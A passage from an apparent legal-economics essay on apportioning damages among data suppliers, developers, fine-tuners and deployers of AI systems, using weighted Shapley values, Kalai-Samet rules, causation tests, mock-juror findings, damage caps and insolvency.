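The companies could also agree on weights by contract, as Shaik proposes for industrial systems. In the clinic case, three contracts would be enough, setting ratios of 1:3 between the supplier and the fine-tuner, 3:2 between the fine-tuner and the developer, and 1:2 between the developer and the clinic. These ratios give the supplier, developer, fine-tuner and clinic weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. But suppose the developer has enough bargaining power to change its ratio with the fine-tuner from 3:2 to 15:1. The weights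 become 1, 0.2, 3 and 0.4, and the supplier's share of the last 60 rises from 6 to about 13 because of a contract it never signed. A court should therefore let each contract shift money only between the companies that signed it.

Even under that limit, a developer could avoid paying by assigning most of the weight to a fine-tuner with so few assets that a large claim would bankrupt it. Reed and colleagues also expect AI providers to resist making promises about the unpredictable actions of autonomous agents. Regulators can counter that resistance. The UK's financial regulator requires firms to obtain certain information and access from their outsourcing suppliers, and suppliers have responded by offering standard terms. A regulator could similarly require AI contracts to include weights within a set range.

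A judge can hear evidence about the actual faults and give reasons for the weights. But the companies will select evidence that suits them, and appeal courts rarely change an apportionment. A judge who already knows the damage figures could also decide what each company should pay and then choose weights to match, because for every division in the core there is a set of weights that produces it. Setting the weights before calculating any payments would make this harder.

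### What mock jurors did with an AI system's share

In most American states, a jury would choose the percentages. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. The participants had at least a bachelor's degree and worked online, without discussing the cases. Each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

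The participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. They then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law uses fault to set payments, and could revise their percentages while a calculator showed the resulting payments.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. They did so in 97 of the 389 usable responses. In 71 of those 97 (73%), participants who had to remove the AI system's fault didn't move all of it to the deployer, and some went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this shift was rescaling, in which everyone's percentage rises in proportion. The victim or the user received more than rescaling would explain in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

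Three participants began with the same percentages for the leaked manuscript and ended with very different ones:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One rescaled | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One moved fault away from the deployer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

These differences would affect the weights. Suppose the deployer and the user shared an indivisible harm. If the weights came from the participant who gave the AI's share to the deployer, the deployer's weight would be about 1.6 times the user's. If they came from the participant who moved fault away from the deployer, it would be two thirds of the user's.

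Seeing the payments had little effect on the fault percentages participants assigned. The researchers tested rules with thresholds, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. Among participants who learned such a rule, 10 of 258 responses crossed the threshold, as did 3 of 131 in a comparison group that hadn't learned it. Some of the changes look strategic. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, and another raised the deployer's from 10% to 51% by assuming a fact that wasn't in the case.

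The Kalai-Samet rule requires weights that specify how much more at fault one party is than another, but the study's participants judged this much less reliably than they judged which party was more at fault. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so, and the researchers used the answers to rank the parties. In the second phase, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the percentages at random. But parties with identical answers received percentages within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% after shuffling.

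The study can't show how jurors would divide liability along a whole supply chain, because the deployer in each case also represented the developer, and no case included a data supplier or fine-tuner. Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between developer and deployer to contracts.

If real jurors have the same difficulty, a legislature could set the weights itself, for example 1 for ordinary carelessness, 2 for recklessness and 3 for ignoring a known danger. Jurors would only have to put each company in one of the three grades, and could do so before they saw any damage figures.

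## What happens when any one of several faults would have been enough?

In the clinic case, every fault behind a given part of the damage was necessary for that part. Other harms have more causes than they need. In an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, two campers named Rosaria and Vincenzo each leave a campfire burning. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge, which either fire would have destroyed by itself. The but-for test clears both campers, because the lodge would have burned without Rosaria's fire and also without Vincenzo's. The *Restatement* therefore treats each camper's negligence as a cause anyway. (If one fire had burned the lodge before the other arrived, the later fire would be a pre-empted cause, which is a separate problem.)

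The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose suppliers A and B each sell a developer a dataset containing the same wrong dose. A model trained on either dataset would have repeated the dose, and a patient suffers an injury worth $60,000. To keep the example simple, only the two suppliers are liable. In thousands of dollars, v(A) = 60, v(B) = 60 and v(AB) = 60, so the dividend of the pair is

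Δ(AB) = 60 − 60 − 60 = −60.

The rule first charges each of the two suppliers 60, the harm it would have caused alone. That brings in 120 for an injury worth 60, so the suppliers get 60 back. With equal weights, each gets back 30 and so pays 30 in the end.

### Who pays when nobody made a difference

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, recommend this equal division. They argue that the but-for test fails because it measures only what each fault adds when all the others are present. The Shapley value also counts what the fault adds to smaller groups of faults, including what it would have done alone.

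This makes the value similar to the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for such cases. Under that test, a fault is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each supplier's fault qualifies, since its own dataset was enough. The NESS test only determines whether a fault was a cause, while the Shapley value also gives an amount. Unequal weights don't change who pays, provided that they are all positive and that extra faults never reduce the damage. Under those conditions, every company whose fault adds damage to at least one group pays something.

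The core is empty here because supplier A would have to pay at least 60, the harm it would have caused alone, and at most zero, since it added nothing to the harm B's data would have caused anyway. Ferey and Dehez accept that any judgment in such a case is open to objection.

Sometimes the core contains only a bad answer. Ferey and Dehez describe a salmon pond that becomes lethal at 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1's chemical was necessary to kill the salmon, but only one of the other firms' was needed as well. The only division in the core makes firm 1 pay for everything, as does the but-for test. Ferey and Dehez consider that hardly fair and prefer the Shapley shares, which are two thirds for firm 1 and a sixth for each of the others. Firms 2 and 3 can still each truthfully object that the salmon would have died without its chemical.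 So we can't require every fair judgment to be in the core, even though that requirement worked well for successive injuries like Mrs Webb's.

### Heavier weights and smaller bills

All of Ferey and Dehez's calculations for overdetermined harm use equal weights. The trouble starts when a court uses unequal ones.

Suppose B had the right to recall its data at any time and A did not, so the court gives B a weight of 2 for its greater control and A a weight of 1. The suppliers still start with charges of 60 each, but B now receives two thirds of the refund. B pays 20 and A pays 40. In general, if the damage is D, A pays

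D × w(B) / [w(A) + w(B)].

Each supplier's share is the other's share of the weight, so the one with more control pays less.

The reversal gets worse with three suppliers. If any one of three datasets would have been enough, each single supplier has a dividend of 100% of the damage, each pair has −100%, and the three together have +100%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first supplier pays, in percent,

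100 − 100 × 1/3 − 100 × 1/4 + 100 × 1/6 = 58.3.

The second pays 26.7% and the third 15%.

In each random order, the first company to arrive causes the whole injury, and later arrivals add nothing to it. Companies with larger weights tend to arrive later, when another company has usually been assigned all the liability. If the weights measure slowness, as *A Note on the Shapley Value* suggests, a slow company owes less because the harm is complete before it arrives, which makes little sense as a way to assign blame.

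Ranked classes produce the most extreme result. As described earlier, a court can excuse a company from shared harm by placing it in a lower class. If a court does this for supplier A here, B gets the whole refund of 60, because only the highest class shares a dividend. B then pays nothing, and A, the company the court wanted to excuse, pays the full 60.

The same problem would arise in the clinic's supply chain if two suppliers had each delivered the wrong doses and either delivery would have been enough. The last 60 would then require faults by the clinic, the developer, the fine-tuner and at least one supplier. With equal weights, each supplier pays 3 and each of the other companies pays 18. Adding a second careless supplier therefore cuts the suppliers' combined bill from 15 to 6.

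If the second supplier's weight doubles to 2 and the others stay at 1, its bill rises from 3 to 4, but the first supplier's bill rises from 3 to 5. At a weight of 12, the second supplier pays 3 again and the first pays 11.25. Of the two suppliers, the one with the larger weight always pays less, whatever weights the other companies have.

### Why the reversal is hard to avoid

With two companies, three of the axioms are enough to force the reversal, so a court could not avoid it by replacing the Kalai-Samet formula with another that satisfies the same three.

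Suppose the data from A and B injured two patients, causing $60,000 of harm to each. As before, either dataset alone would have injured the first patient. The second patient's injury required both, because the model combined a wrong unit from A with a wrong concentration from B. Across both patients, A's data alone would have caused $60,000 of harm, B's alone would have caused $60,000, and together they caused $120,000. Each supplier therefore adds exactly $60,000 of harm, whatever the other does. By efficiency, additivity and the dummy player axiom, each must pay $60,000 in total.

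If the court wants B to pay twice as much as A for the second patient, A pays 20 and B pays 40. But each must pay 60 in total, so A pays 40 and B pays 20 for the first patient. Any rule that satisfies these three axioms gives the same result.

Changing the odds of each order of arrival doesn't get around this. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), the mathematician Robert Weber showed that a rule is an average over random orders if and only if it is efficient, linear and monotonic and charges nothing to players who never contribute. With three companies, a court could choose unusual odds that usually put the most blameworthy company either first or last. That company would then pay the most both when one fault is enough and when all three are necessary. But with only two companies, raising the odds that one comes last lowers the odds that it comes first.

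The reversal could also surprise a judge who had carefully set the weights by comparing companies two at a time, as Ertemel allows. Those comparisons concern only harms that needed every fault, but the resulting weights would also determine the shares when any one fault would have been enough.

### The dual weighted value

Kalai and Samet's second family of rules, the dual weighted values, uses the same weights but applies them to a different set of damage figures. It replaces v(S) with

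v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

While v(S) is the damage that the companies in S would have caused alone, v*(S) is the damage they added to what the other companies would have caused. With three contaminated datasets, correcting one or two would have prevented nothing, so v* is the whole damage for all three suppliers together and zero for any smaller group. These are the same values as for a harm that required all three suppliers, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 give shares of 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%, and the supplier with the largest weight now pays the most.

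The dual can also be computed by reversing the random orders. Companies with larger weights then tend to arrive first, and when any one fault is enough, the first company in each order is charged for the whole harm.

When all the faults are necessary, the expensive position is last, and the dual produces the opposite error. If a harm needs all three suppliers' errors, the dual charges them 58.3%, 26.7% and 15%. In the original clinic case, with one supplier and the earlier weights, the two families give these bills in thousands of dollars:

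| Company (weight) | Weighted Shapley value | Dual weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (1) | 6 | 33.1 |
| Developer (2) | 28 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuner (3) | 18 | 7.8 |
| Clinic (4) | 68 | 32.7 |

Under the dual, the clinic pays slightly less than the supplier, even though it has four times the supplier's weight and bears the first 12 alone.

The choice between the two families should depend on how many faults the damage needed. Kalai and Samet describe the first family as suited to sharing revenue and the second as suited to allocating costs, but they illustrate the second with a particular kind of cost, which a group incurs in full as soon as any one member takes part. A water pipe that costs the same whether it serves one house or ten is an example. The lodge fire has that structure. The last 60 in the clinic case is also a cost, but it arises only if all four companies are at fault,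 so a court can't choose the second family just because damages are a cost.

With two companies, a court could stay with one family and adjust the weights, because swapping the companies' weights turns one family's shares into the other's. But with three or more companies and positive weights, Kalai and Samet prove that a rule from one family agrees with a rule from the other in every game only if both use equal weights.

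For example, a court might keep the first family and replace the weights of 1, 2 and 3 with their reciprocals, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. When any one of the three datasets is enough to cause the harm, the shares become 12.9%, 33.9% and 53.2%. The order is right, but the third supplier now pays about four times as much as the first instead of three times. The court would also have to switch back to the original weights for any part of the harm that needed all three errors.

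Kalai and Samet also give a version of the partnership axiom for the dual family. When any one member of a group does as much damage as the whole group, this version requires the members to divide their joint bill as they would if they were alone in such a case. With three or more companies, only the ordinary Shapley value satisfies both versions as well as efficiency, additivity, the dummy player axiom and the strengthened positivity axiom. A court that wants this consistency for both kinds of harm therefore has to give up unequal weights.

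### Three people leaning on a car

Some harms need more than one fault but not all of them. In another example from the *Restatement*, which Ferey and Dehez analyse, Paul parks his car at a mountain lookout. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on it, and it rolls over a low curb and falls down the mountain. Any two of them could have moved the car together, but none could have moved it alone.

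A model could fail in the same way if it learned a wrong dose only when at least two of its three data suppliers repeated the error. Each pair of suppliers then has a dividend of 100% of the damage. The pairs' dividends add up to 300%, so the group of all three has a dividend of −200%, which brings the total back to 100%.

With equal weights, each person pays a third. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the shares in percent are:

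- Able: 100 × 1/3 + 100 × 1/4 − 200 × 1/6 = 25
- Baker: 100 × 2/3 + 100 × 2/5 − 200 × 2/6 = 40
- Charlie: 100 × 3/4 + 100 × 3/5 − 200 × 3/6 = 35

These shares neither rise nor fall steadily with the weights. The second person to arrive pays for the car, because that is when the push becomes strong enough. Able has the smallest weight and usually arrives first, while Charlie usually arrives last, so Baker is the most likely to be second. If Charlie's weight were 10 and the other two had weights of 1, Charlie would pay only 15% and the others 42% each.

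The dual gives the same 25%, 40% and 35%, because the second of three people is still second when the order is reversed. The damage figures are also the same in both versions. One person would have caused no damage alone and added none to what the other two would have caused. Any two people would have caused all the damage without the third, and added all of it to what the third would have caused alone. Changing families therefore can't fix this case.

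The core is empty here too. In Dehez's test for three players, a non-empty core requires the damage figures for the three pairs to add up to no more than twice the total. For the car, they add up to three times the total.

Whether weights work properly depends on how much redundancy there is. The law professor Michael Green, whom Ferey and Dehez quote, imagines a worker exposed to 105 units of asbestos when 100 are enough to cause lung cancer. Each of 21 companies supplied 5 units. None made a difference by itself, but any two could have prevented the disease. Suppose instead that the 21 companies supply training data, each with one contaminated batch, and that one company has a weight of 3 while the others have weights of 1. That company's share depends as follows on how many bad batches the model needed to learn the error:

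| Bad batches needed | Weighted Shapley value | Dual weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13.0% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 13.0% |

With equal weights, the company's share would always be 4.8%. The Kalai-Samet rule works almost normally in Green's situation, where only one batch is superfluous. If one batch would have been enough, tripling the company's weight nearly eliminates its liability. If the model needed 11 batches, the company's share is below 4.8% under both families.

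In a real case, the developer may not know whether the model needed one bad batch or twenty. The number needed wouldn't affect the 21 shares if the weights were equal, but with unequal weights the most careless supplier could pay 13% of the damages or almost nothing, depending on that number.

### Choosing a family for each part

A court could use the first family for the parts of the damage that needed every fault, and its dual for the parts that any one fault would have caused. If suppliers A and B have weights 1 and 2, B then pays 40 and A pays 20 for each patient, whether the harm needed both faults or only one.

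Many cases don't separate so cleanly. In the salmon pond, the harm required firm 1's chemical and at least one of the other two. Suppose firm 2 has a weight of 1 and firm 3 a weight of 2, and the court is considering two possible weights for firm 1.

| Rule | Firm 1's weight | Firm 1 pays | Firm 2 pays | Firm 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Shapley | 1 | 58.3% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Weighted Shapley | 3 | 85% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
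| Dual | 1 | 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Dual | 3 | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The weighted Shapley value correctly raises firm 1's share when its weight rises, but it wrongly charges firm 3 less than firm 2. Its dual puts firms 2 and 3 in the right order but lowers firm 1's share when firm 1's weight rises. There is only one loss of salmon, so the court can't apply each method to a separate part of it.

This repair also gives up additivity. If the court divides the two patients' injuries separately, A pays 40 in total and B pays 80. If it adds the injuries together first, each supplier pays 60 under either family. Ferey and Dehez, who use the example of polluters that destroy two fish farms, consider additivity a strong argument for the Shapley value.

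A court might reasonably prefer 40 and 80, because the patients are different people and the *Restatement* already requires juries to divide each indivisible part separately. But the combined damage figures would be the same if A alone had injured one patient and B alone had injured the other, and then each supplier should clearly pay 60. To tell the two cases apart, the court would have to record how the faults combined for each patient. If one patient had suffered both injuries, B could reduce its share by 20 by persuading the court that they were a single loss.

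### Inverting the weights for negative dividends

Haeringer keeps a single procedure but divides positive and negative dividends differently. He divides positive dividends in proportion to the weights, as before, and negative dividends in proportion to the reciprocals of the weights, because he thinks a strong bargainer should get more of a gain and bear less of a loss. In damages, a negative dividend is a refund, so a heavily weighted company gets less of it.

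This works with two suppliers. The reciprocals of 1 and 2 are 1 and 1/2, so A receives two thirds of the refund of 60. A pays 20 and B pays 40, as they do when both datasets are necessary.

Haeringer uses a game to illustrate what Owen noticed in 1968, that raising a player's weight can lower its share. If the game's values are damages, players 1 and 2 together cause 12, either of them with player 3 causes 6, and all three together still cause only 12. With weights of 1 each, they pay 5, 5 and 2. If player 3's weight rises to 3, it pays 1.8 and the others pay 5.1 each. Adding a fault never reduces the damage in this game, so the problem can arise even when faults don't cancel each other out.

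Under Haeringer's rule, raising a company's weight can never lower its bill, because its share of each positive dividend cannot fall and its share of each refund cannot rise. Haeringer also proves that this is the only rule satisfying a list of axioms that includes efficiency, the dummy player axiom and a limited form of additivity, which applies to two games if each group's dividend has the same sign in both.

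The two patients' injuries don't meet that condition, because the pair's dividend is −60 for the first patient and +60 for the second. If the court treats the injuries separately, A pays 40 in total and B pays 80. If it treats them together, the pair's dividends cancel, leaving no shared part to divide by weight, and each supplier pays 60. The result under Haeringer's rule therefore depends on how the court groups the losses, as it does when the court chooses a family for each part.

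Haeringer's rule can also award companies money for having been at fault. If any one of three datasets would have been enough to cause the harm and the weights are 1, 2 and 3, the shares are −25%, 40% and 85%. The first supplier would receive a quarter of the damages, and the other two would pay 125% between them. For Paul's car, the shares are −51%, 52% and 99%, so Able would receive about half the car's value for having helped to push it off a mountain. Haeringer points out that the rule can produce negative amounts. These may be tolerable when a strong bargainer gains at a weak one's expense, but no court could order them in these cases.

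Manuel and Martín (2020), in *A Monotonic Weighted Shapley Value*, instead give up efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the original total. They adjust each group's dividend for how willing its members are to cooperate and then apply the ordinary Shapley value. Their monotonicity result is for superadditive games, in which two separate groups produce at least as much together as the sum of what each produces alone. Paul's car meets that condition, but the two campfires don't, because together they destroy one lodge instead of two. Manuel and Martín justify giving up efficiency by saying that the players cooperate imperfectly. That reason doesn't carry over to damages, because the injury has already happened in full and the victim is entitled to full compensation.

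A simpler option is to use weights only where every fault was necessary, and equal shares otherwise. A would then pay 30 for the first patient and 20 for the second, and B would pay 30 and 40. The totals of 50 and 70 still differ from the 60 each that an additive rule requires, but nobody receives money for being at fault, and greater control never reduces a company's bill. However, a supplier that ignored repeated warnings would pay no more for the first patient than one that made an honest mistake.

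## Which axioms fail when the thing divided is causal harm?

Kalai and Samet wrote their axioms for revenues and costs in general, and some features of damages don't fit those axioms even when all the weights are equal. One company's safeguard can reduce the harm that another's fault causes, and the law may cap damages or leave part of the loss with the victim. Pre-emption is a more basic problem because it concerns the damage figures that every axiom applies to.

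### Two bugs one second apart

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent manage its customer database with software tools from two vendors, A and B. Each tool has a bug that makes it erase the whole database. A's tool runs first and erases everything, which costs the shop $100,000. B's tool runs one second later, when nothing is left to erase. In thousands of dollars, v(A) = 100, v(B) = 100 and v(AB) = 100.

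The figures would be the same if both tools had erased the database at the same instant. With equal weights, each vendor pays 50 either way. That split is defensible for simultaneous bugs, but here A's tool ran first and B's bug destroyed nothing. No other formula based only on v can fix this, because v doesn't depend on which tool ran first. A formula that charged A the full 100 would be right when A's tool ran first, but it would wrongly clear B when B's tool ran first and did the damage.

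Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that v rests on no specific assumption about how each player's conduct is connected to the harm. They imagine adding a driver named Smith, who was speeding on a distant highway, to the three people who leaned on Paul's car. Smith correctly owes nothing under v, because he adds nothing to the damage of any group. But v gives no basis for clearing vendor B, because its bug would have caused the whole loss if A's tool had worked properly.

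A court could make the formula give the right answer by putting A in a lower class, so that A pays everything. But the court would already have to know that A's bug caused the damage, and the formula would add nothing to that finding.

The better reply is to ask who actually caused the harm before building the game. Under the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), A's bug caused the loss and B's did not. Any set of conditions in which B's bug was necessary for the loss would have to include a database one second after noon, when none existed. The set for A's bug needs only a database at noon, which did exist.

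Tests based on what would have happened otherwise have more trouble. G'sell (2016), in *Causation, Counterfactuals and Probabilities in Philosophy and Legal Thinking*, explains how the philosopher David Lewis tried to repair them. Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connected them, each depending on the one before. This fails for "late" pre-emption, in which one process causes the harm before a second one can. G'sell's example is a man injured by one car who would otherwise have been hit by another. The two bugs have the same structure, because the loss of the data doesn't depend on what A's tool did at noon. Lewis later proposed asking whether changing when and how the supposed cause happened would have changed when and how the effect happened.

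The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. One version of their test removes a fault while holding some other facts as they really were. A model of the shop would include a variable for whether each tool erased data. If we hold fixed the fact that B's tool didn't and remove A's bug, the database survives, so A's bug is a cause. If we remove B's bug instead, A's tool still erases everything, whichever of the actual facts we hold fixed, so B's bug is not a cause.

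The result depends on those extra variables. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire that starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. In a model of the shop with only that structure, the data would be lost if either bug were present, and nothing would distinguish the two bugs. The harm game is such a model, since it includes the faults and the final damage but nothing in between. Halpern accepts that two closely related models can give different causes for the same event. He considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the events better, as they already do in legal disputes.

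Tests for causation sometimes give different results. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), a woman is a cause of a man's death under the first two Halpern-Pearl definitions, but not under the NESS test or Halpern's later definition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) restates NESS using causal models and finds that it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition on all the examples originally given for that definition, though not in every possible case. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) combines the two approaches. Under its definition, a fault is a cause only if it passes the NESS test and different conduct would not have led to the same harm by the same route. If A's tool had been sound, the data would still have been lost, but by a longer route through B's tool, so A's bug counts as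 a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adopts this definition as the causal condition for holding an AI system responsible. For two bugs a second apart, B's bug is not a cause under any of these tests.

After this screening, A owes the full 100 in the shop's case, so there is nothing left to divide. In a longer supply chain, screening can instead change how the loss is divided. Suppose two suppliers had sent the clinic's fine-tuner the same wrong doses, and the fine-tuner's software had kept the first copy and deleted the second as a duplicate. Without screening, equal weights would charge each supplier 3 of the last 60 and the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic 18 each. If screening removes the second supplier, the first supplier and the other three companies pay 15 each. The causal finding alone raises the first supplier's bill fivefold, with the weights still equal.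 If the fine-tuner had trained on both copies, both suppliers would be causes and the original division would stand.

Halpern's framework includes a *degree of responsibility*, but it can't replace a method for dividing liability. A person's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote decides the result, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so a court can't use them directly as shares of one bill, which must add up to 1.

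The screening must also change the damage figures. If the court removed B from the shop's case but still counted B's bug when calculating the damage, the data would have been lost whatever A did, and A would owe nothing either. The court therefore has to calculate the damage as if B's tool had no bug.

Courts sometimes take the pre-empted event into account when they measure damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.*, a New Hampshire case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy lost his balance on a bridge and was falling towards the rocks when he grabbed electric wires that the company had negligently left exposed. The current killed him. The court limited the damages to the value of his prospects at that moment, when he was already likely to be killed or badly hurt. The company therefore owed less because of the fall, even though the electrocution pre-empted it. A court could distinguish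 the shop's case on the ground that the pre-empted event there was another vendor's fault. Otherwise each vendor could use the other's bug as a defence, and the shop would collect nothing.

### Safeguards and errors that cancel

The positivity axiom rules out negative shares only if adding a fault never reduces the damage, but a safeguard is supposed to reduce it. Suppose a developer's model (M) would cause damage of 100 alone, and a fine-tuner's filter (F) cuts this to 70. If the court treats the filter as the fine-tuner's contribution, v(M) = 100, v(F) = 0 and v(MF) = 70, so the pair's dividend is −30. With equal weights, the developer pays 85 and the fine-tuner receives 15.

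The victim still receives 70, but the developer pays more than the victim lost and the fine-tuner profits from the injury. The purpose of a contribution claim is to share a debt among the companies that owe it, even if one could defend paying the fine-tuner as a reward for preventing harm.

This result depends on comparing the fine-tuner's actual work with having no fine-tuner. For negligence, the better baseline is a fine-tuner who took reasonable care, and using it changes the figures.

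| What the court compares the filter with | v(M) | v(MF) | Developer pays | Fine-tuner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| A reasonable filter that would have left damage of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| A better filter that would have left damage of 40 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 15 |

The fine-tuner's filter is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the fine-tuner took reasonable care and owes nothing. In the third, its filter helped but fell short of reasonable care, so the fine-tuner shares liability for the 30 of harm that a better filter would have prevented.

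The fine-tuner might also have done more than the law required. If a reasonable filter would have left damage of 90 and the actual one left 70, the court should keep the actual filter in every comparison, so the developer owes 70. Using the reasonable filter instead would charge the developer for 20 of harm that never happened.

Changing the baseline doesn't help when two faults cancel each other. Suppose a developer's model overstates doses and a clinic's faulty unit conversion understates them. The first error alone would cause damage of 100 and the second 60, but together they cause only 20. With equal weights, the developer pays 30 and the clinic receives 10, so the clinic profits from its own carelessness because its error offset part of the developer's.

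In another version of Paul's car, Ferey and Dehez have A push with a force of 5 and B with a force of 20, while C pushes the other way with 15. A force of 10 in either direction is enough to destroy the car. B and C together produce a net force of only 5, and A's push raises it to 10. With equal weights, each pays a third. If the weights were 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, B, who pushed hardest, would receive 12.5% of the car's value instead of paying.

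Ferey and Dehez exclude offsetting benefits from their model of successive injuries. Outside that model, a court could refuse to let any share fall below zero. The clinic with the faulty conversion would then pay nothing and the developer would pay 20. This rule is sensible, but it breaks additivity. If the clinic also owed 30 for a separate injury, it would pay 30 if the court handled the injuries separately but 20 if it handled them together.

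### Losses the companies shouldn't or can't pay

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N). The companies should owe that total only if their faults caused all the harm it includes, and they will pay it in full only if all of them can be found and are solvent.

Failing to subtract harm that would have occurred anyway distorts the shares. Suppose the clinic's patient would have suffered another 10 of damage even if everyone had been careful, and the court fails to subtract it. Every group's figure is then 10 too high, as if any one company's fault had been enough to cause that 10. With equal weights, each of the four companies pays an extra 2.5. If the hosting company that only sent out wrong invoices is included as a fifth company, it becomes liable too. It is no longer a dummy player, because the figures show damage of 10 when it alone is at fault, and each of the five companies pays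 2 of the 10.

If the court subtracts this harm, the patient bears it. Defendants in American courts can ask for this subtraction. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.*, the plaintiff had a schizophrenic reaction after an accident, and the court held that the defendants could explore whether the illness might have developed anyway.

Counting a careless victim as a player keeps the shares adding up to v(N), but threshold rules can override those shares. Suppose the patient's share of the 120 is 60. The companies' combined share in the harm game is then also 60, but they pay nothing under a rule that gives nothing to victims who are at least half at fault.

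Insolvency doesn't change a company's share, but it prevents the court from collecting it. If the solvent companies must cover the missing share, the court has to choose how to divide it among them. The usual method divides it in proportion to each company's share of the whole bill, which can charge a company for a part of the harm it didn't cause. With equal weights in the clinic case, a bankrupt developer would owe 39, made up of 24 for the part it shared with the clinic and 15 for the part all four companies shared.

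| How the missing 39 is divided | Supplier | Fine-tuner | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the bankruptcy | 15 | 15 | 51 |
| In proportion to those shares | 22.2 | 22.2 | 75.6 |
| Separately for each part | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Under the proportional method, the supplier and the fine-tuner each pay more than 20, which is a third of the last 60, because they help to cover the 48 that they did not help to cause. Dividing each part separately avoids this. The clinic covers the missing 24, and the three solvent companies split the missing 15 equally. The Kalai-Samet rule gives the same result if the court puts the bankrupt developer in a lower class.

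If the clinic were bankrupt, this method could not fully compensate the patient. The clinic's missing review would have caused 12 of the damage even if the other companies had been careful, so none of them caused that 12. The *Restatement*, as Ferey and Dehez quote it, holds that "no party should be liable for harm it did not cause". On that principle, the solvent companies pay 108 and the patient loses the other 12, even under joint and several liability.

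Other contributors may be hard to identify, as Reed and colleagues note, or impossible to find. Suppose the clinic's contaminated records had come from an anonymous upload to a public website. If the court treats the records as a background fact, the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic divide the last 60 and pay 20 each. If it keeps the unknown uploader in the game, each pays 15 and somebody has to bear the other 15.

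An industry fund could cover the uploader's 15. The patient would then recover everything, and the identified companies would pay only for their own faults. Hilbert, who presents pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability, points to two American models. Under the Superfund system for cleaning up polluted sites, each contributing party is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The compensation fund for vaccine injuries pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

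Suppose a court knows that one of two suppliers delivered the wrong dose, but not which one. Only those two can be liable, the damage is 100, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that supplier A did it. Averaging the two possible games by their probabilities gives v(A) = 70, v(B) = 30 and v(AB) = 100, so A pays 70 and B pays 30 whatever their weights. One of them therefore pays despite having done nothing wrong. In the preface to Ferey and Dehez, Deffains calls it an error to charge an uninvolved defendant 50 out of 100, and equally an error to charge only 50 to the defendant who caused all the damage. Deffains thinks shares based on probability reduce the error but weaken prevention, because they tie what a firm pays to the number of possible culprits instead of to its own activity.

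### Caps on damages

Additivity requires a court to reach the same result whether it divides two losses separately or together. A cap on total recovery prevents this. Suppose vendors A and B each cause separate damage of 80 to the same customer, and a statute caps the customer's recovery at 100. Each loss is below the cap, so a court that divided them separately would charge each vendor 80, for a total of 160. If the court divided them together, it could charge the vendors only 100 in total.

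If the court applies the cap to the damage figures before it divides them, v(A) = 80, v(B) = 80 and v(AB) = 100. The pair's dividend is −60, although neither vendor's conduct affected the other's. With weights of 1 for A and 3 for B, A gets back 15 and B gets back 45:

- Vendor A: 80 − 15 = 65
- Vendor B: 80 − 45 = 35

The weights would have made no difference without the cap, because the vendors shared no harm. The cap alone makes the vendor with three times the weight pay about half as much as the other vendor.

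A cap on damages can also leave companies that contributed to the harm with no share of the liability. In the clinic case, suppose the law limits the patient's damages to 60. The developer's and the clinic's faults are enough to reach that figure without the contaminated records, so the supplier and the fine-tuner add nothing to any group. With the earlier weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the supplier and the fine-tuner pay nothing, the developer pays 16 and the clinic pays 44.

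The court can avoid both results by dividing the full damage first and then reducing every share by the same percentage. The two vendors would pay 50 each. In the clinic case, a cap of 60 would halve the shares of 6, 28, 18 and 68 to 3, 14, 9 and 34. This approach is right if the cap only limits what the victim can recover and isn't meant to change who caused what.

A cap that protects only one company needs different treatment. If the developer's contract with the clinic caps what the developer owes the clinic at 10, the court can calculate the developer's share of 28 as usual and have the clinic absorb the other 18. The supplier and the fine-tuner didn't sign that contract, so their bills shouldn't change.

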